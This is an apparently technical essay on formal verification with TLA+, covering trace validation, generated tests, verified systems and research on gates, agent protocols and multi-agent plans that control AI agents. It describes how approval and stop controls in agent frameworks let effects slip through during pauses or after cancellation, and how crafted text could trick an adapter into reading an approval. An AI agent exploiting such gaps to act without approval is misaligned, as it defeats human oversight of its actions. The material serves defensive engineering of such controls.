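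Some mismatches came from differences in the level of detail. The logs didn't record lost messages, so the team let any messages disappear before each step. When a server receives a message from a newer leader, the code updates the server's record of the current leader's term and handles the message in one step. The specification had two steps, which the team combined for validation. A gate that automatically approves and pays small amounts might need the same treatment if it logs both actions as a single event. The engineer would match that event to `Approve` followed by `Execute`.

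When a log failed to match, TLC produced no counterexample, so Howard and colleagues usually compared the last state of the longest partial match with the next line of the log. They also had TLC follow one run as far as possible before trying another, instead of working through all of them together, because one matching run is enough. For one log, this cut the search time from about an hour to less than a second.

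Trace validation exposed a serious safety bug in which the leader could decide that a transaction was final after a negative reply from another server. The team then made the specification more accurate and wrote new tests, which revealed a serious liveness bug involving servers that retired too early. The project found six subtle bugs in the design and code before they could affect customers. The checks now run automatically as developers change the code. Once the team trusted the specification, they began designing changes in it first.

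The logs come from tests, since the team leaves the logging out of production versions. They record the length of each server's copy of the transaction log but not its contents, so wrong contents could go unnoticed. A payment gate could record every request in full in production, since it needs an audit log there anyway and handles few requests. An engineer could validate that log every night, although by then any unapproved payment would already have gone out.

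### MongoDB's failed attempt

Two engineers at MongoDB tried trace validation in 2020 and gave up after ten weeks. *eXtreme Modelling in Practice* describes their attempt to check the database server against a specification of how servers learn which writes a majority of them have copied. They hoped to use logs from 423 handwritten tests and from randomised ones, and to repeat the work for other specifications with little extra effort.

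To put events in order, they ran all the servers on one machine and made each one wait for the clock to reach the next millisecond before logging an event. Each server also had to log a change after it took effect but before any other server could see it. To read its own state at that moment, the server needed several locks, and taking them in the wrong order could make the program freeze. Solving this for the specification's actions took about a month.

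Of the 423 tests, 120 failed once the logging was on. The engineers then checked logs from only five handwritten tests and one randomised test. Only one of the five handwritten tests passed. In the randomised test, the log violated the specification after four steps, which left the other 2,683 steps unchecked. The server was counting copies of a write on newly added machines that had not yet saved it safely. This was a real defect, but MongoDB already knew about it and had scheduled a repair.

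For each mismatch, the engineers could fix the code, avoid the problem in testing, change the specification or edit the log. They edited the log when a new server copied only recent entries but the specification had it copy all of them. A script filled in the missing entries, and the engineers worried that a mistake in the script could hide a bug in the server. Additions to the specification increased its number of states from 42,034 to 371,368 and TLC's running time from 2 seconds to 14 minutes. The engineers concluded that every further specification would take nearly as much effort as the first.

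Both companies had to rewrite much of their specifications. MongoDB added or changed 252 of 345 lines, and Microsoft made 107 changes to its main specification. The test setups probably explain much of the difference in outcome. Microsoft's test program ran the election code in a fixed order and separately from most of the system, whereas MongoDB logged from inside a full database with many threads. Microsoft's team also included Kuppe, who could add missing features to TLC, while the MongoDB engineers found TLC too slow for logs of thousands of events.

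They advise anyone who plans to validate logs to write a specification whose actions correspond to sections of code that run without interruption and whose variables are easy to record. This is much easier for a new gate than for an old database, because the same team can choose the specification's actions and the log's events together.

### Tests, replays and random comparisons

MongoDB had more success with the reverse method, generating tests from the specification. Its Realm Sync product lets a phone app change data offline and merge the changes later. The company was rewriting the server in Go while the apps kept their C++ code, and both programs had to merge changes in exactly the same way. The hardest part was a set of 21 merging rules for lists, about 1,000 lines of C++. Engineers wrote these rules in TLA+ in about 40 hours. They then used TLC's exploration to generate tests with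 expected results and ran the tests on both programs.

Merging suits this method because the same changes always give the same result. The MongoDB engineers had ruled the method out for the database server, where an election can happen at any time. To make the server follow a chosen sequence, they would have had to add pauses that changed its behaviour. The Realm Sync engineers copied the specification from the C++ code, so a mistake in that code could have become an expected result. They guarded against this with an invariant that all copies of the data agree once nothing is left to merge. MongoDB later used the same method to test its storage engine.

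For the payment gate with one request, TLC finds ten states, and the gate can receive four external events: submit, approve, reject and stop. Testing every event in every state takes 40 tests. In nine of them, the event should change the state, and in the other 31 the gate should ignore it. Programmers often forget to test the events that should be ignored. The tests also need a way to keep the gate from paying on its own while the approved state is being checked. Because each test sends one event at a time, none of them checks how the gate handles a stop that arrives in the middle of a payment.

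An engineer can test for that by *replaying a counterexample*. In TLC's counterexample for the split gate, the stop comes between `Begin` and `Finish`. To replay it, the engineer connects the program to a fake bank, pauses the program just before it calls the bank, presses the stop button, and lets the program continue. If the fake bank receives the payment, the program has the flaw. Khan ran similar tests by cancelling runs in Python frameworks. A replay checks only one order of events, so a program that passes may still fail if the stop arrives slightly later.

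Constraint solvers can also supply counterexamples for replay. *FCP* (2026), which concerns the verification of code written by language models, used the solver Z3 to look for inputs that broke a requirement, then ran the code on them. The study also gives a rough idea of how often limited checks miss violations. In 1,535 cases, a requirement had passed a check over a limited range of inputs. Proofs confirmed the requirement in full in 1,517 of these cases and up to a bound in 11, and it turned out to be false in the other seven. The cases came from eight small programming tasks, so the share of missed violations could be quite different for a gate with several threads.

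The last of these methods is to compare the program with a simple model on *random operations*. The model of the gate can be a few dozen lines of ordinary code that store a status for each request. A test generates thousands of random events, sends each one to both the model and the gate, and compares their answers. The test can include restarts, malformed requests and anything else the gate might receive, even if the TLA+ specification leaves it out. It should use only a few requests, because many bugs appear only after several events on the same request. With a hundred requests, two successive events concern the same one only 1% of the time.

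Random testing may still miss the interesting runs. Microsoft's team built an early version of a random tester for CCF but abandoned it because it didn't reach enough of the system's behaviour. However, MongoDB's randomised test immediately reproduced the problem with newly added servers. A random tester can also supply logs for trace validation, which then needs no separate model.

### Bugs in verified systems

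In *An empirical study on the correctness of formally verified distributed systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested distributed software from IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three research projects whose programmers had proved their code correct. The study found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the few hundred lines that connect the verified code to everything else, two were in the specifications, and three were in the verification tools. One tool could report that a program had passed when it had not. None of the bugs was in the protocols, whereas all the unverified systems in the study had protocol bugs. The unverified systems were larger products with more features and many users, so the comparison is uneven, but the proofs seem to have prevented bugs in the part they covered.

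Most of the bugs at the boundary came from ordinary assumptions about networks and disks. A gate has a similar boundary in its *adapters*, the code that translates between the gate and the agent, the reviewer's screen or the bank.

| Assumption behind a bug | What could happen to a gate |
|---|---|
| One read from the network returns a whole request (Verdi) | The adapter misses the last digits of an amount |
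| The network loses nothing (Chapar) | A stop command disappears |
| Spaces and line breaks only separate commands (Verdi) | An agent puts a line break in a payment reference, and the adapter reads the rest as an approval |
| A crash can't interrupt a disk operation | Half of an approval record survives a restart |

The third is especially dangerous for a gate because an agent, or someone manipulating the agent, can choose the text. A specification that represents requests only as `r1` and `r2` can't show this problem.

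Misconfiguration can also defeat a correct gate. If somebody points the gate at a test database in which every request counts as approved, it will pay them all. The operating system may also report that it has saved a log entry while the entry is still in memory, so a power cut can erase the record of a payment that went out.

Fonseca and colleagues built a set of testing tools that catch 13 of the 16 bugs. Some cause faults in the network and file system, and others add deliberate mistakes to the code to check that the verifier rejects them. Five of the eleven boundary bugs concerned communication, so the researchers recommend verified libraries for sending and receiving requests. If a gate's design has already passed TLC and a team has a week to work on it, they should probably spend that week on the adapters.

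### Proving the code itself

Until recently, proofs of real programs took experts years, so few companies considered them. AI agents have reduced the cost. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) puts the average at a few dollars per line of code, though this varies a lot between algorithms and models. At three dollars a line, verifying a 2,000-line gate would cost $6,000. The cost could well be higher, because a gate has to handle crashes, several threads and a bank that may not answer, while much cryptographic code only turns an input into an output.

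Proving each part of a program correct does not by itself prove the whole program correct. In *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026), AI agents tried to verify a C implementation of SHA-256, a standard method for computing a digital fingerprint of a file. One general-purpose agent proved 11 of the 25 functions and another proved 19. Both left defects in the specifications and gaps in the evidence that the functions worked together. The same model proved all 25 with a system designed for this work, and people reviewed whether the result met the requirements. For a gate, an agent might prove that one function pays only approved requests and that another handles stops correctly, but leave unproven how the two behave when they run at the same time.

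The largest example so far is Google DeepMind's proof of Signal's encryption code, announced in November 2026. WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same protocol as Signal, a messaging app. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), researchers and AI models translated the security goals into formal statements, and human experts reviewed every one. AI agents then wrote the proofs in Lean, and the whole project took four weeks. DeepMind says nobody had verified the implementation of such a widely used protocol before, by any method.

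The proof is about the compiled program, the instructions that the processor carries out, so it would also catch a mistake by the compiler. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the proof's two main parts are about 1.2 million lines of Lean for the reasoning behind the protocol and 5.3 million that connect that reasoning to the instructions. As a test, the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved that both altered versions were insecure. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, citing *Wired*, reports that the work found no new vulnerabilities in Signal. DeepMind has not disclosed the cost, and it benefited from Signal's own earlier verification work.

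That earlier work includes proofs by the company Cryspen for the core of a newer part of the protocol. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* explains that these proofs run automatically and flag any code change that breaks an invariant. A company that keeps changing its gate would need something similar, because a proof about one version of the code does not cover later versions.

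The Signal proof also has limits. Libnanews' *Signal* reports that it rests on some 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the machine, which people have to trust. The proof assumes that the low-level cryptographic components are correct and does not cover the rest of the app. Tom's Hardware points out that it probably wouldn't catch code added to the app to copy messages. Similarly, a proof about a gate wouldn't catch payments that go around it.

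When code is easier to prove correct, there is less need for trace validation and generated tests, but the design still needs a specification. A proof that the gate pays only when the database returns "approved" does not establish that this result is up to date. That depends on how the database, the reviewer's program and the gate work together, which a short TLA+ specification can describe before anyone has written the code. In the Signal project, too, reasoning about the protocol was a separate part of the proof.

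A team still has to decide what to prove. DeepMind's researchers spent most of their effort on specifications and concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove." Swarat Chaudhuri, one of them, told *Wired* that he didn't want AI to write both the goals and the proofs, which he compared to taking an exam you wrote yourself. *FCP* describes a task about gift cards in which the AI models that wrote the code and those that turned the requirements into formal statements misread the same requirement in the same way. The proofs succeeded for every requirement, including the misread one.

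## Three specifications of software that controls AI agents

In 2026, three research projects applied TLA+ to the software around AI agents. *Stop Means Stop*, a July preprint by the independent researcher Khan, specifies a gate much like the payment gate. *AgentRFC*, a March preprint by Zheng and Zhang, turns the written standards for agent communication into TLA+. *TraceFix*, by Xia, Li and colleagues, is about groups of agents that share work and equipment. It appeared at an ACM conference in May and is the only one of the three to have passed peer review.

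### What operators expect from a stop

Frameworks for building agents let an operator pause a run for approval, cancel it or set a time limit. Khan states in four clauses what an operator would expect from these controls.

| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| B1 | While a run waits for approval, none of its gated effects happens |
| B2 | A rejected effect never happens |
| B3 | When a run resumes, each effect happens at most once |
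| B4 | After the caller has seen a cancellation or timeout, no further effect of the run happens |

The frameworks' makers never formally promised any of this. Khan infers it from the names of the controls and from the documentation, so he calls a violation a mismatch between what operators expect and what they get, and leaves the makers to decide whether the mismatch is a bug.

He tested six frameworks with small programs that contain no AI model, so the results depend only on the frameworks. CrewAI lets people review an action only after it has happened, so B1 and B2 do not apply to it.

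| Clause | Broken in | Kept in |
|---|---|---|
| B1 and B2 | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK | None |
| B3 | LangGraph, LangGraph.js | LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK |
| B4 after a cancellation | All six, for at least some tools | None |
| B4 after a timeout | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, Microsoft Agent Framework | LlamaIndex Workflows, OpenAI Agents SDK, CrewAI |

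CrewAI satisfies B4 only technically, because it reports the timeout after the late action has finished. The caller therefore waits past the deadline, and the action still takes effect.

B1 fails because these frameworks can run several actions from one step at the same time. If one action needs approval, the framework pauses it and lets the others finish. By the time the reviewer rejects the paused action, the others have already taken effect, which also violates B2. B3 fails in LangGraph because it resumes a paused part of the program by rerunning that part from the beginning, which repeats anything done before the pause. The three frameworks that satisfy B3 save the completed work instead.

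To check that his small programs were not special cases, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph. All 577 effects that shared a step with the approval happened during the pause, and none of the 694 effects that came later did.

Khan argues that designers have only three options if actions in a step can run at the same time and an approval pauses only its own action. They can make the other actions wait for the decision, which gives up some of the speed of running them together. They can let the other actions' effects happen during the pause. Or they can add a component, outside the step's own schedule, that has to let each effect through. A framework could include such a component, but Khan built his as a separate program, SoundGate, so that one gate would work with all six frameworks and keep working when they change.

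### How often the approval failure occurs

An action can take effect during an approval pause only if the agent requests it in the same step as the action awaiting approval, so the failure rate depends on the model and the task. Khan ran four models in LangGraph on three tasks that tend to produce such requests. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The rate was 44% for GPT-4o, 19% for Llama 3.3, 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for a DeepSeek model. With SoundGate in place, no action took effect during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs.

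Khan wrote these tasks himself. On customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a public benchmark, GPT-4o and a Claude model mostly looked things up in parallel and then acted one step at a time. GPT-4o combined two or more consequential actions in 9 of 52 batches, and the Claude model never did. But when Khan gave GPT-4o tasks with two independent consequential steps, such as deploying a program and telling the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. About a third of the τ-bench tasks also need at least two consequential actions.

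Khan found 13 public reports of related failures in the frameworks' issue trackers. None describes an effect that happened while somebody was still deciding whether to approve it, although an operator might well not notice one. He calls the problem latent, which seems right, because it is rare given how current models behave, but nothing in the frameworks prevents it.

### How SoundGate decides

Before a tool causes an effect, it sends SoundGate the name of the run, a key that identifies the effect, and a flag that says whether the effect needs approval. Khan's gate then makes these checks in order:

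1. If somebody has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this effect, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a reviewer has rejected this effect, refuse.
4. If the effect needs approval, hold it.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The TLA+ specification has actions for submitting an effect, deciding on it, cancelling a run and closing a run. Closing marks a run as finished and deletes the records of its effects so that the gate's memory does not fill up. Without the record of a released payment, the gate could treat a late retry as a new request, so SoundGate refuses everything from a closed run before it looks up the effect.

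In a simplified form, with new names, the main invariant has three parts.

```
Safe ==
  /\ released \cap rejected = {}
  /\ held \cap (released \cup rejected) = {}
  /\ \A e \in released \cup rejected \cup held : e.run \notin closed
```

`\cap` gives the elements that two sets share, and `e.run` is the run to which effect `e` belongs. The first line means that no effect is both released and rejected. Model checking exposed a defect, since fixed, in which a late rejection broke this rule. The second line means that a held effect has no decision yet, and the third means that the gate keeps no records of effects from closed runs.

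`Safe` alone does not show that approvals work, because a gate that released every effect immediately would never hold or reject anything, and so would satisfy all three lines. Khan covers this with separate rules about the gate's answers. They require the gate to hold an effect that needs approval until somebody decides, never to release a rejected effect, to release each effect at most once, and to refuse everything from a cancelled run.

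### The bounds and the proof

Khan ran TLC on three instances and found no violation in the final design.

| Runs | Effects per run | Distinct states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 729 |
| 3 | 3 | 804,357 |
| 4 | 3 | 74,805,201 |

The largest search took about 29 minutes on 16 threads. TLC estimated a 0.18% chance that two states shared a fingerprint, which could have caused it to skip part of the search.

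The totals are exactly 27², 93³ and 93⁴. Each run has 27 possible states with two effects, or 93 with three, and every combination of the runs' states can occur. This is expected if the runs do not affect each other, as Khan intends. Adding the fourth run made the search 93 times as large but introduced no new kind of interaction, so checking 75 million states provides hardly better evidence than checking 804,357.

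The TLAPS proof matters more than the TLC results because it shows that the invariant is inductive for any number of runs and effects. TLAPS split the proof into 68 claims and accepted all of them. The proof uses the same specification as the TLC runs, so both results are about the same design.

### From the specification to the Rust code

SoundGate is written in Rust. Khan used five methods to check its logic, but only two of them ran the real code.

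| Method | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verus, a proof tool for Rust | A model of the gate that handles one request at a time | 11 items proved |
| TLC | The TLA+ specification, with up to four runs | No violation |
| TLAPS | The same specification, at any size | 68 claims proved |
| Loom, which tries every order in which threads can act | The real code, with two threads | 3 tests passed |
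| Random comparison | The real code and an executable copy of the Verus model | No difference in 12 million operations |

The random comparison covered the gate's stored records as well as its answers. It found no difference in 12 million operations, which suggests an error rate below about 1 in 4 million, but only for operations generated in the same way. Khan also tried all 20 possible operations in all 729 states for two runs with two effects each, a total of 14,580 cases, and again found no difference.

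He then put five deliberate mistakes into the gate to test these checks. The exhaustive comparison caught four, and Loom caught the fifth, which has an effect only when a decision and a cancellation arrive at the same time. Khan also tried to check the Rust code directly with Kani, the tool that Amazon used for Firecracker, but the search stalled on Rust's standard data structures.

Khan is inconsistent about which defects this work uncovered. In one passage, he names a mix-up between two runs that used the same key, and the deletion of old records in the wrong order. In another, he names the late rejection and a way to release a held effect twice. Random testing found the double release. Model checking found the late rejection, so TLA+ helped find at least one real defect, but the paper is unclear about whether it helped find others.

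### What SoundGate's proofs leave out

Khan's proofs cover only the gate's answers. Any conclusion about effects also requires complete mediation, an assumption he states throughout. He tested the effects by connecting SoundGate to all six frameworks and repeating each failure he had measured there. The gate blocked every failure in all five repetitions. In 20 customer-service episodes, it also released all 20 legitimate changes that the agent submitted, with a typical delay of about a millisecond.

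Even with complete mediation, B4 is stronger than what he proved. B4 forbids effects after a cancellation, but the proof only rules out releases, so a payment released before the cancellation can still take effect after it. A team that promises B4 to its customers should mention this gap or close it with a lock.

The approval flag is another weak point. SoundGate holds only the effects whose flag requires approval and releases the others at once, even while somebody is deciding on a held effect. If a programmer forgets to set the flag on refunds, refunds go out during that wait, as before.

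The rule against duplicates can also lose a payment. Suppose a tool gets its release and crashes before it contacts the bank. When it tries again, the gate refuses the request as a duplicate, so the payment is never made. This does not violate B3, which requires "at most once", and a missed payment is usually better than a double one. Khan leaves liveness out of the specification, but he did test a timer that rejects an effect if nobody decides in time, which keeps requests from waiting forever.

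### Turning protocol documents into TLA+

Khan specified his own program, but Zheng and Zhang had to start from other people's standards for five agent protocols. The best known are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to tools, and Agent-to-Agent (A2A), which lets agents hand each other tasks. The other three are the Agent Negotiation Protocol (ANP), the Agent Communication Protocol and the Agent Client Protocol.

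If a TLA+ model is based on a general impression of a protocol document, a violation may come from an error in the model rather than a flaw in the protocol. Zheng and Zhang try to prevent this by making every part of the model traceable to a source. They first collect the documents and rank them, so that the official rules take precedence over examples and diagrams. They then extract each clause that affects behaviour and record whether it is a requirement ("must"), a recommendation ("should") or an option ("may"). For MCP, this produced 37 clauses from eight documents.

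Each clause then becomes a record with fixed fields. For example, "when a session ends, the server should revoke its credential" would become roughly this record.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Who acts | The server |
| Trigger | The session ends |
| Change | The credential becomes "revoked" |
| Strength | Should |
| Kind of step | Protocol |
| Source | The document and clause |

The trigger becomes the guard of a TLA+ action, and the change becomes a formula with a primed variable. Steps fall into three kinds: those that the protocol permits, accidents such as a network error, and those that only an attacker would take. A counterexample therefore shows whether the violation requires an attacker or can arise in normal use.

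The invariants come from 11 principles. Eight concern security, such as verifiable identities, limits on delegation, explicit consent and complete audit records. The other three require well-defined messages, a complete description of how sessions begin and end, and safety when protocols work together. Some formulas are weaker than the principles. For example, the audit rule only compares totals.

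TLC normally stops at the first violation, so Zheng and Zhang check each invariant in a separate run. Their instances have two or three agents and two capabilities. They report 33 violations across five protocols and 11 principles. A full matrix would have 55 entries, but some may be missing, because they also write that the Agent Communication Protocol failed four of seven principles checked. A principle that passes in these small instances could still fail in larger ones, but the small size does not weaken the violations they found.

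### Broken rules, missing rules and modelling errors

A violation in such a model is not necessarily a bug in anybody's software. Zheng and Zhang sort their findings by cause.

| Finding | Meaning | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Broken rule | The protocol forbids the behaviour, but the software allows it | Report a bug to the software's makers |
| Missing rule | The protocol allows the behaviour, because the rule is absent or too weak | Propose a change to the standard |
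| Modelling error | The TLA+ model assumes something that the documents do not support | Correct the model |

They have two further categories, one for a weak rule combined with unsafe software and one for text too ambiguous to settle the question. ANP, which exists only as a white paper, has the highest share of ambiguous findings.

They also label each invariant by its basis in the standard. For example, MCP recommends keeping logs, so software that keeps none ignores advice. A2A has no rule about how much authority an agent may delegate, so software that sets no limit complies with A2A. The 33 violations include cases like these, so they should not be read as 33 security holes.

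The model checker contributes less to some of these results than a reader might assume from the count. If a standard has no rule about audit records and the model follows the standard, the audit invariant fails as soon as an agent sends a message, which anyone who had read the standard closely could have predicted. If the standard has a "must" rule, the modeler has to decide whether participants always obey it, in which case the invariant holds by construction, or may ignore it, in which case the invariant can easily fail. Readers would need the full models to judge these choices, but the preprint prints only one of the invariants in TLA+.

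The counterexamples are more useful as tests. A small program for each protocol translates TLA+ action names into real calls, so a counterexample can run against real software. Zheng and Zhang report 42 tests of the standard software for two protocols and of official example servers. They report no tests of running software for the other three. Some of the MCP tests inspect source code instead of running it.

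According to the introduction, these tests confirmed violations, but in the discussion the testing is still under way. Zheng and Zhang are withholding the detailed results until the affected makers have had time to respond. This is normal in security research, but it means outsiders cannot check the results yet.

### Protocols joined by a bridge

Companies often connect two protocols with a program called a bridge, which passes the results of one into the other. Zheng and Zhang built five models of such combinations and wrote 21 invariants for them. TLC found violations of 20. For example, one invariant requires every bridge operation to appear in the audit records of at least one protocol. Neither protocol has a rule about bridges, so an operation can be missing from both.

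Zheng and Zhang stress that none of the 20 violations appears when each protocol is checked alone, but none could, because the models of single protocols contain no bridge. They also acknowledge that the one invariant that passed holds by construction. The result of 20 violations out of 21 invariants therefore mainly reflects that nobody has written rules for bridges. Another invariant is meant to ensure that a flaw in one protocol does not correlate with changes in the other. Checking for correlation requires comparing runs, so an invariant about single states can only approximate it and may raise false alarms.

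A team building a bridge could still use the invariants as requirements. The team could specify a bridge that keeps its own log and passes on only the permissions it received, then check whether the violations disappear. This would test a design, which none of the five models does.

### Repairing a plan from counterexamples

Xia and colleagues study agents that work at the same time and share resources, such as a laboratory instrument or a build server. In their system, Claude Opus 4.6 takes a description of the task in ordinary language and lists the agents, the locks on shared resources, and the channels through which agents may send each other messages. It then writes a PlusCal process for each agent. If TLC finds a violation, the model receives the counterexample and corrects the PlusCal, repeating this until TLC finds no violations.

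TLC checks that two agents never hold the same lock, that the agents never deadlock, and that no locks or unread messages remain when all the agents have finished. These properties do not cover the quality of the work or whether the agents are authorised to do it.

One of the 48 test tasks is to write a long survey paper. Four researchers, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor share six locks and 17 channels. In the first version, the analyst answered one request from each researcher and then stopped. TLC found a run of 97 steps in which the reviewer asks a researcher for revisions and the researcher sends the analyst a second request. The analyst has already stopped, so nobody answers the request. The researcher waits for the analyst, the reviewer waits for the researcher, and the editor waits for the reviewer. In the repaired version, the analyst keeps working until every researcher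 has reported being done. After a similar repair to the reviewer, TLC searched 7.7 million states and found no violation.

Of the 48 tasks, 30 passed TLC at the first attempt, including 14 of the 16 easy tasks but only 4 of the 16 hard ones. The other 18 passed after one to four repairs. All nine tasks that used only locks passed at the first attempt. The failures occurred in tasks that used messages, especially when an agent could retry. Of the 29 repairs, 20 were for deadlocks, five for searches that took too long, three for syntax errors, and one for a message left unread.

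### The message limit

The instances have up to seven agents and, by default, at most three waiting messages per channel. Xia and colleagues describe this limit as an invariant, so TLC reports a violation if a fourth message arrives. This is much better than a state constraint, which would make TLC skip the rest of the run without reporting anything. If the invariant holds, no channel ever contains more than three messages, so the result also applies to channels without a limit.

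However, they write that they sometimes lowered the limit when searches were slow. Lowering the limit in an invariant either leaves the search unchanged or makes the invariant fail. It would speed up the search only if the limit also cut runs short, and then the check covered less than the description suggests.

Xia and colleagues repeated the check for five of the hardest tasks with limits of three, five and seven, and four passed each time. The fifth, a manufacturing task, ran out of time at all three limits, although it is among the 48 tasks that passed. The version that passed was presumably simpler. Xia and colleagues concede that some repairs meant to speed up slow searches removed retries or choices that the original task called for. In those cases, the result applies to the simplified plan.

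### Why verified agents still deadlock

After the check, Xia and colleagues copy each agent's PlusCal process into its prompt. AI models then carry out the plan in a simulation, where a monitor rejects any message or lock request that is not on the permitted list. To measure the value of the check, they ran two versions of the plan for each of 15 tasks, one that TLC had rejected and one that had passed. They kept everything else the same, including the monitor.

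| | Rejected by TLC | Passed by TLC |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock | 31.1% | 14.1% |
| Average share of the task completed | 72.6% | 82.1% |

In a livelock, the agents keep acting but make no progress. Each group had 135 runs, so the percentages correspond to 42 and 19 failures. The difference was largest when the simulation included faults such as a failed instrument. Every task in this comparison had a version that TLC rejected, so the figures are weak evidence about the tasks that passed at the first attempt.

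Most runs of the rejected plans did not deadlock, because a deadlock occurs only when events happen in a particular order. In one software task, TLC had found that a developer and a build program could each hold a lock that the other needed. None of the nine runs of that plan deadlocked, so testing alone could have missed the fault.

The 14.1% remains because the monitor does not enforce the order of steps. Suppose a plan tells two agents, both AI models reading prompts, to lock the microscope first and the freezer second. One follows the plan, but the other locks the freezer first. Each then waits for the lock that the other holds. The monitor permits all these requests because both agents may use both locks. TLC never explored this run because the PlusCal process does not allow it.

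The payment gate avoids this weakness because it tracks each request's status and rejects a payment that comes before its approval. Xia and colleagues suggest a similar improvement, which they have not tested: the monitor would track each agent's place in its process and reject steps out of order. It still could not make an idle agent continue. TLC also did not check for livelock. Xia and colleagues left liveness out on the grounds that a reviewer may legitimately keep rejecting a document.

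### Strict control and finished work

A larger experiment compared four ways of running the agents on 48 tasks, with two AI models and three levels of faults. It ran each combination three times, for a total of 3,456 runs. The table gives the results for the stronger model, gpt-5-mini.

| Method | Runs that completed the whole task | Deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Plan in the prompt, with the monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
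| Plan in the prompt, without the monitor's list | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator handles all locks and messages | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Agents only chat with each other | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The mediator had the fewest deadlocks but finished fewer than half the tasks, because it could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. It would have scored best on a test that counted only deadlocks. The designers of a gate face the same choice between avoiding deadlocks and finishing tasks.

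Xia and colleagues partly credit the verified plans for these results. But the agents in the second row had prompts based on the same plans, so the gap between the first two rows measures the effect of the monitor. The comparison of 15 tasks is better evidence of the effect of verification.

### Verified, tested and assumed

| | Khan | Zheng and Zhang | Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the TLA+ model | The gate's decisions | Five protocols and five combinations | 48 plans for groups of agents |
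| Largest instance | 4 runs with 3 effects each | 2 or 3 agents, 2 capabilities | 7 agents |
| Result | No violation in the final design | 33 violations, and 20 of 21 for combinations | All plans passed, some after repairs |
| Proof for any size | Yes | No | No |
| Evidence from running software | 12 million comparisons, and tests in six frameworks | 42 tests, with details withheld | 3,456 simulated runs, and 270 for the comparison of plans |
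| Main assumption | Every effect passes through the gate | The models represent the documents fairly | Agents follow the steps in their prompts |

The three kinds of software differ in how closely they can follow a specification. SoundGate's decisions come from a small program with fixed rules, so Khan could compare the program with a model of it, state by state. Zheng and Zhang study software that other organisations write and change, so a test that passed for one version may fail for the next. In TraceFix, an AI model reads the specification and carries it out, and no proof about the plan can guarantee that the model will do so correctly. A company with a choice should therefore put its important rules into a program like SoundGate's and use prompts only where an occasional wrong step does little harm.

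Only Xia and colleagues measured whether verification improved the results. Khan compared frameworks with and without SoundGate, but not a verified gate with an unverified one, so his experiments don't show how much the proofs added to ordinary care and testing. Nobody has yet published an independent replication of any of the three. Khan's would be the easiest to repeat, since his probes need no AI model and he has made the code and the checkers' logs available for review.

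## Having AI models write the specifications and proofs

The main objection to TLA+ has always been the effort it takes. Amazon's engineers took weeks to learn it, and Microsoft's team spent two person-months on a 390-line specification of Cosmos DB. *SysMoBench*, a 2026 benchmark for AI models that write specifications, calls formal models "notoriously expensive to write and maintain". AI models can now do much of this work. In TraceFix, for example, Claude used TLC's counterexamples to correct its own plans. How much effort AI models save depends on whether a team needs a specification of something it has only described in English, a specification of existing code, or a proof.

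### From a description to a specification

For *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) collected 205 specifications from the TLA+ Foundation's public examples, most with comments in ordinary language, and used 26 as tests. They ran 25 open models on each test with four kinds of prompt, and five commercial models with one kind. They checked the syntax of the results with a parser, then ran TLC on those that parsed.

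| Models | Prompt | Correct syntax | Passed TLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 open models | Three worked examples | 26.6% | 0% |
| 25 open models | Three worked examples and guidance on each part | 24.9% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5 | Three worked examples | 100% | 26.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Three worked examples | 92.3% | 11.5% |

With the other two prompts, the open models had to complete a partly written specification. At most 14.2% of the results parsed, and none passed TLC.

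The zeros are weak evidence about the models, because Bisharat and colleagues attribute at least 97% of those failures to problems with the test set-up, such as modules that TLC couldn't find. The same problems may have lowered the commercial models' scores, because those models had the same kind of prompt as the open models in the first row.

Many of the syntax errors came from habits in other languages. Models wrote the mathematical sign ∧ where the parser expected `/\`, or ended lines with semicolons as in Java. Some left their reasoning in the file, wrote several times more text than needed, or omitted the row of equals signs that closes a module. The parser catches such errors, and a short script could fix many of them. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones rarely have trouble with syntax.

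It is harder to measure whether a specification means what its author intended. Bisharat and colleagues count a pass from TLC as "semantic correctness", but a payment gate that misspells "approved" passes all its safety checks while never paying anyone. Failures can be just as uninformative. With the prompt that produced all the open models' passes, 110 of 122 TLC failures came from an invalid configuration file. The test specifications are also public, so the models may have seen the answers during training.

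An English description usually leaves some questions open. "No payment goes out after a stop" could mean after the operator presses the button or after the command reaches the gate. An engineer who writes the formula by hand has to notice the ambiguity and ask. An AI model can pick one meaning without telling anyone, and TLC will accept either. A team that delegates the writing should therefore ask the model to list the choices it made.

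### From code to a specification

A model can answer many of these questions from existing code, if it reads the code. *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?*, a May 2026 SIGOPS article by some of the researchers behind SysMoBench, describes asking Claude to specify etcd's version of the Raft protocol. The result parsed and ran in TLC, but it was essentially the specification from the Raft paper's appendix and had little to do with etcd.

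SysMoBench tries to test whether a model writes a specification based on the code it is given or is just recalling one from memory. It gives the model the source code of one of eleven systems and runs four tests on the specification the model writes.

| Test | Scores of leading models |
|---|---|
| Does it parse? | Nearly 100% for most |
| Does TLC run it without errors? | 30% to 92% |
| Does it match logs of the real program? | About 46% on average |
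| Does it satisfy the invariants the system should have? | About 41% on average |

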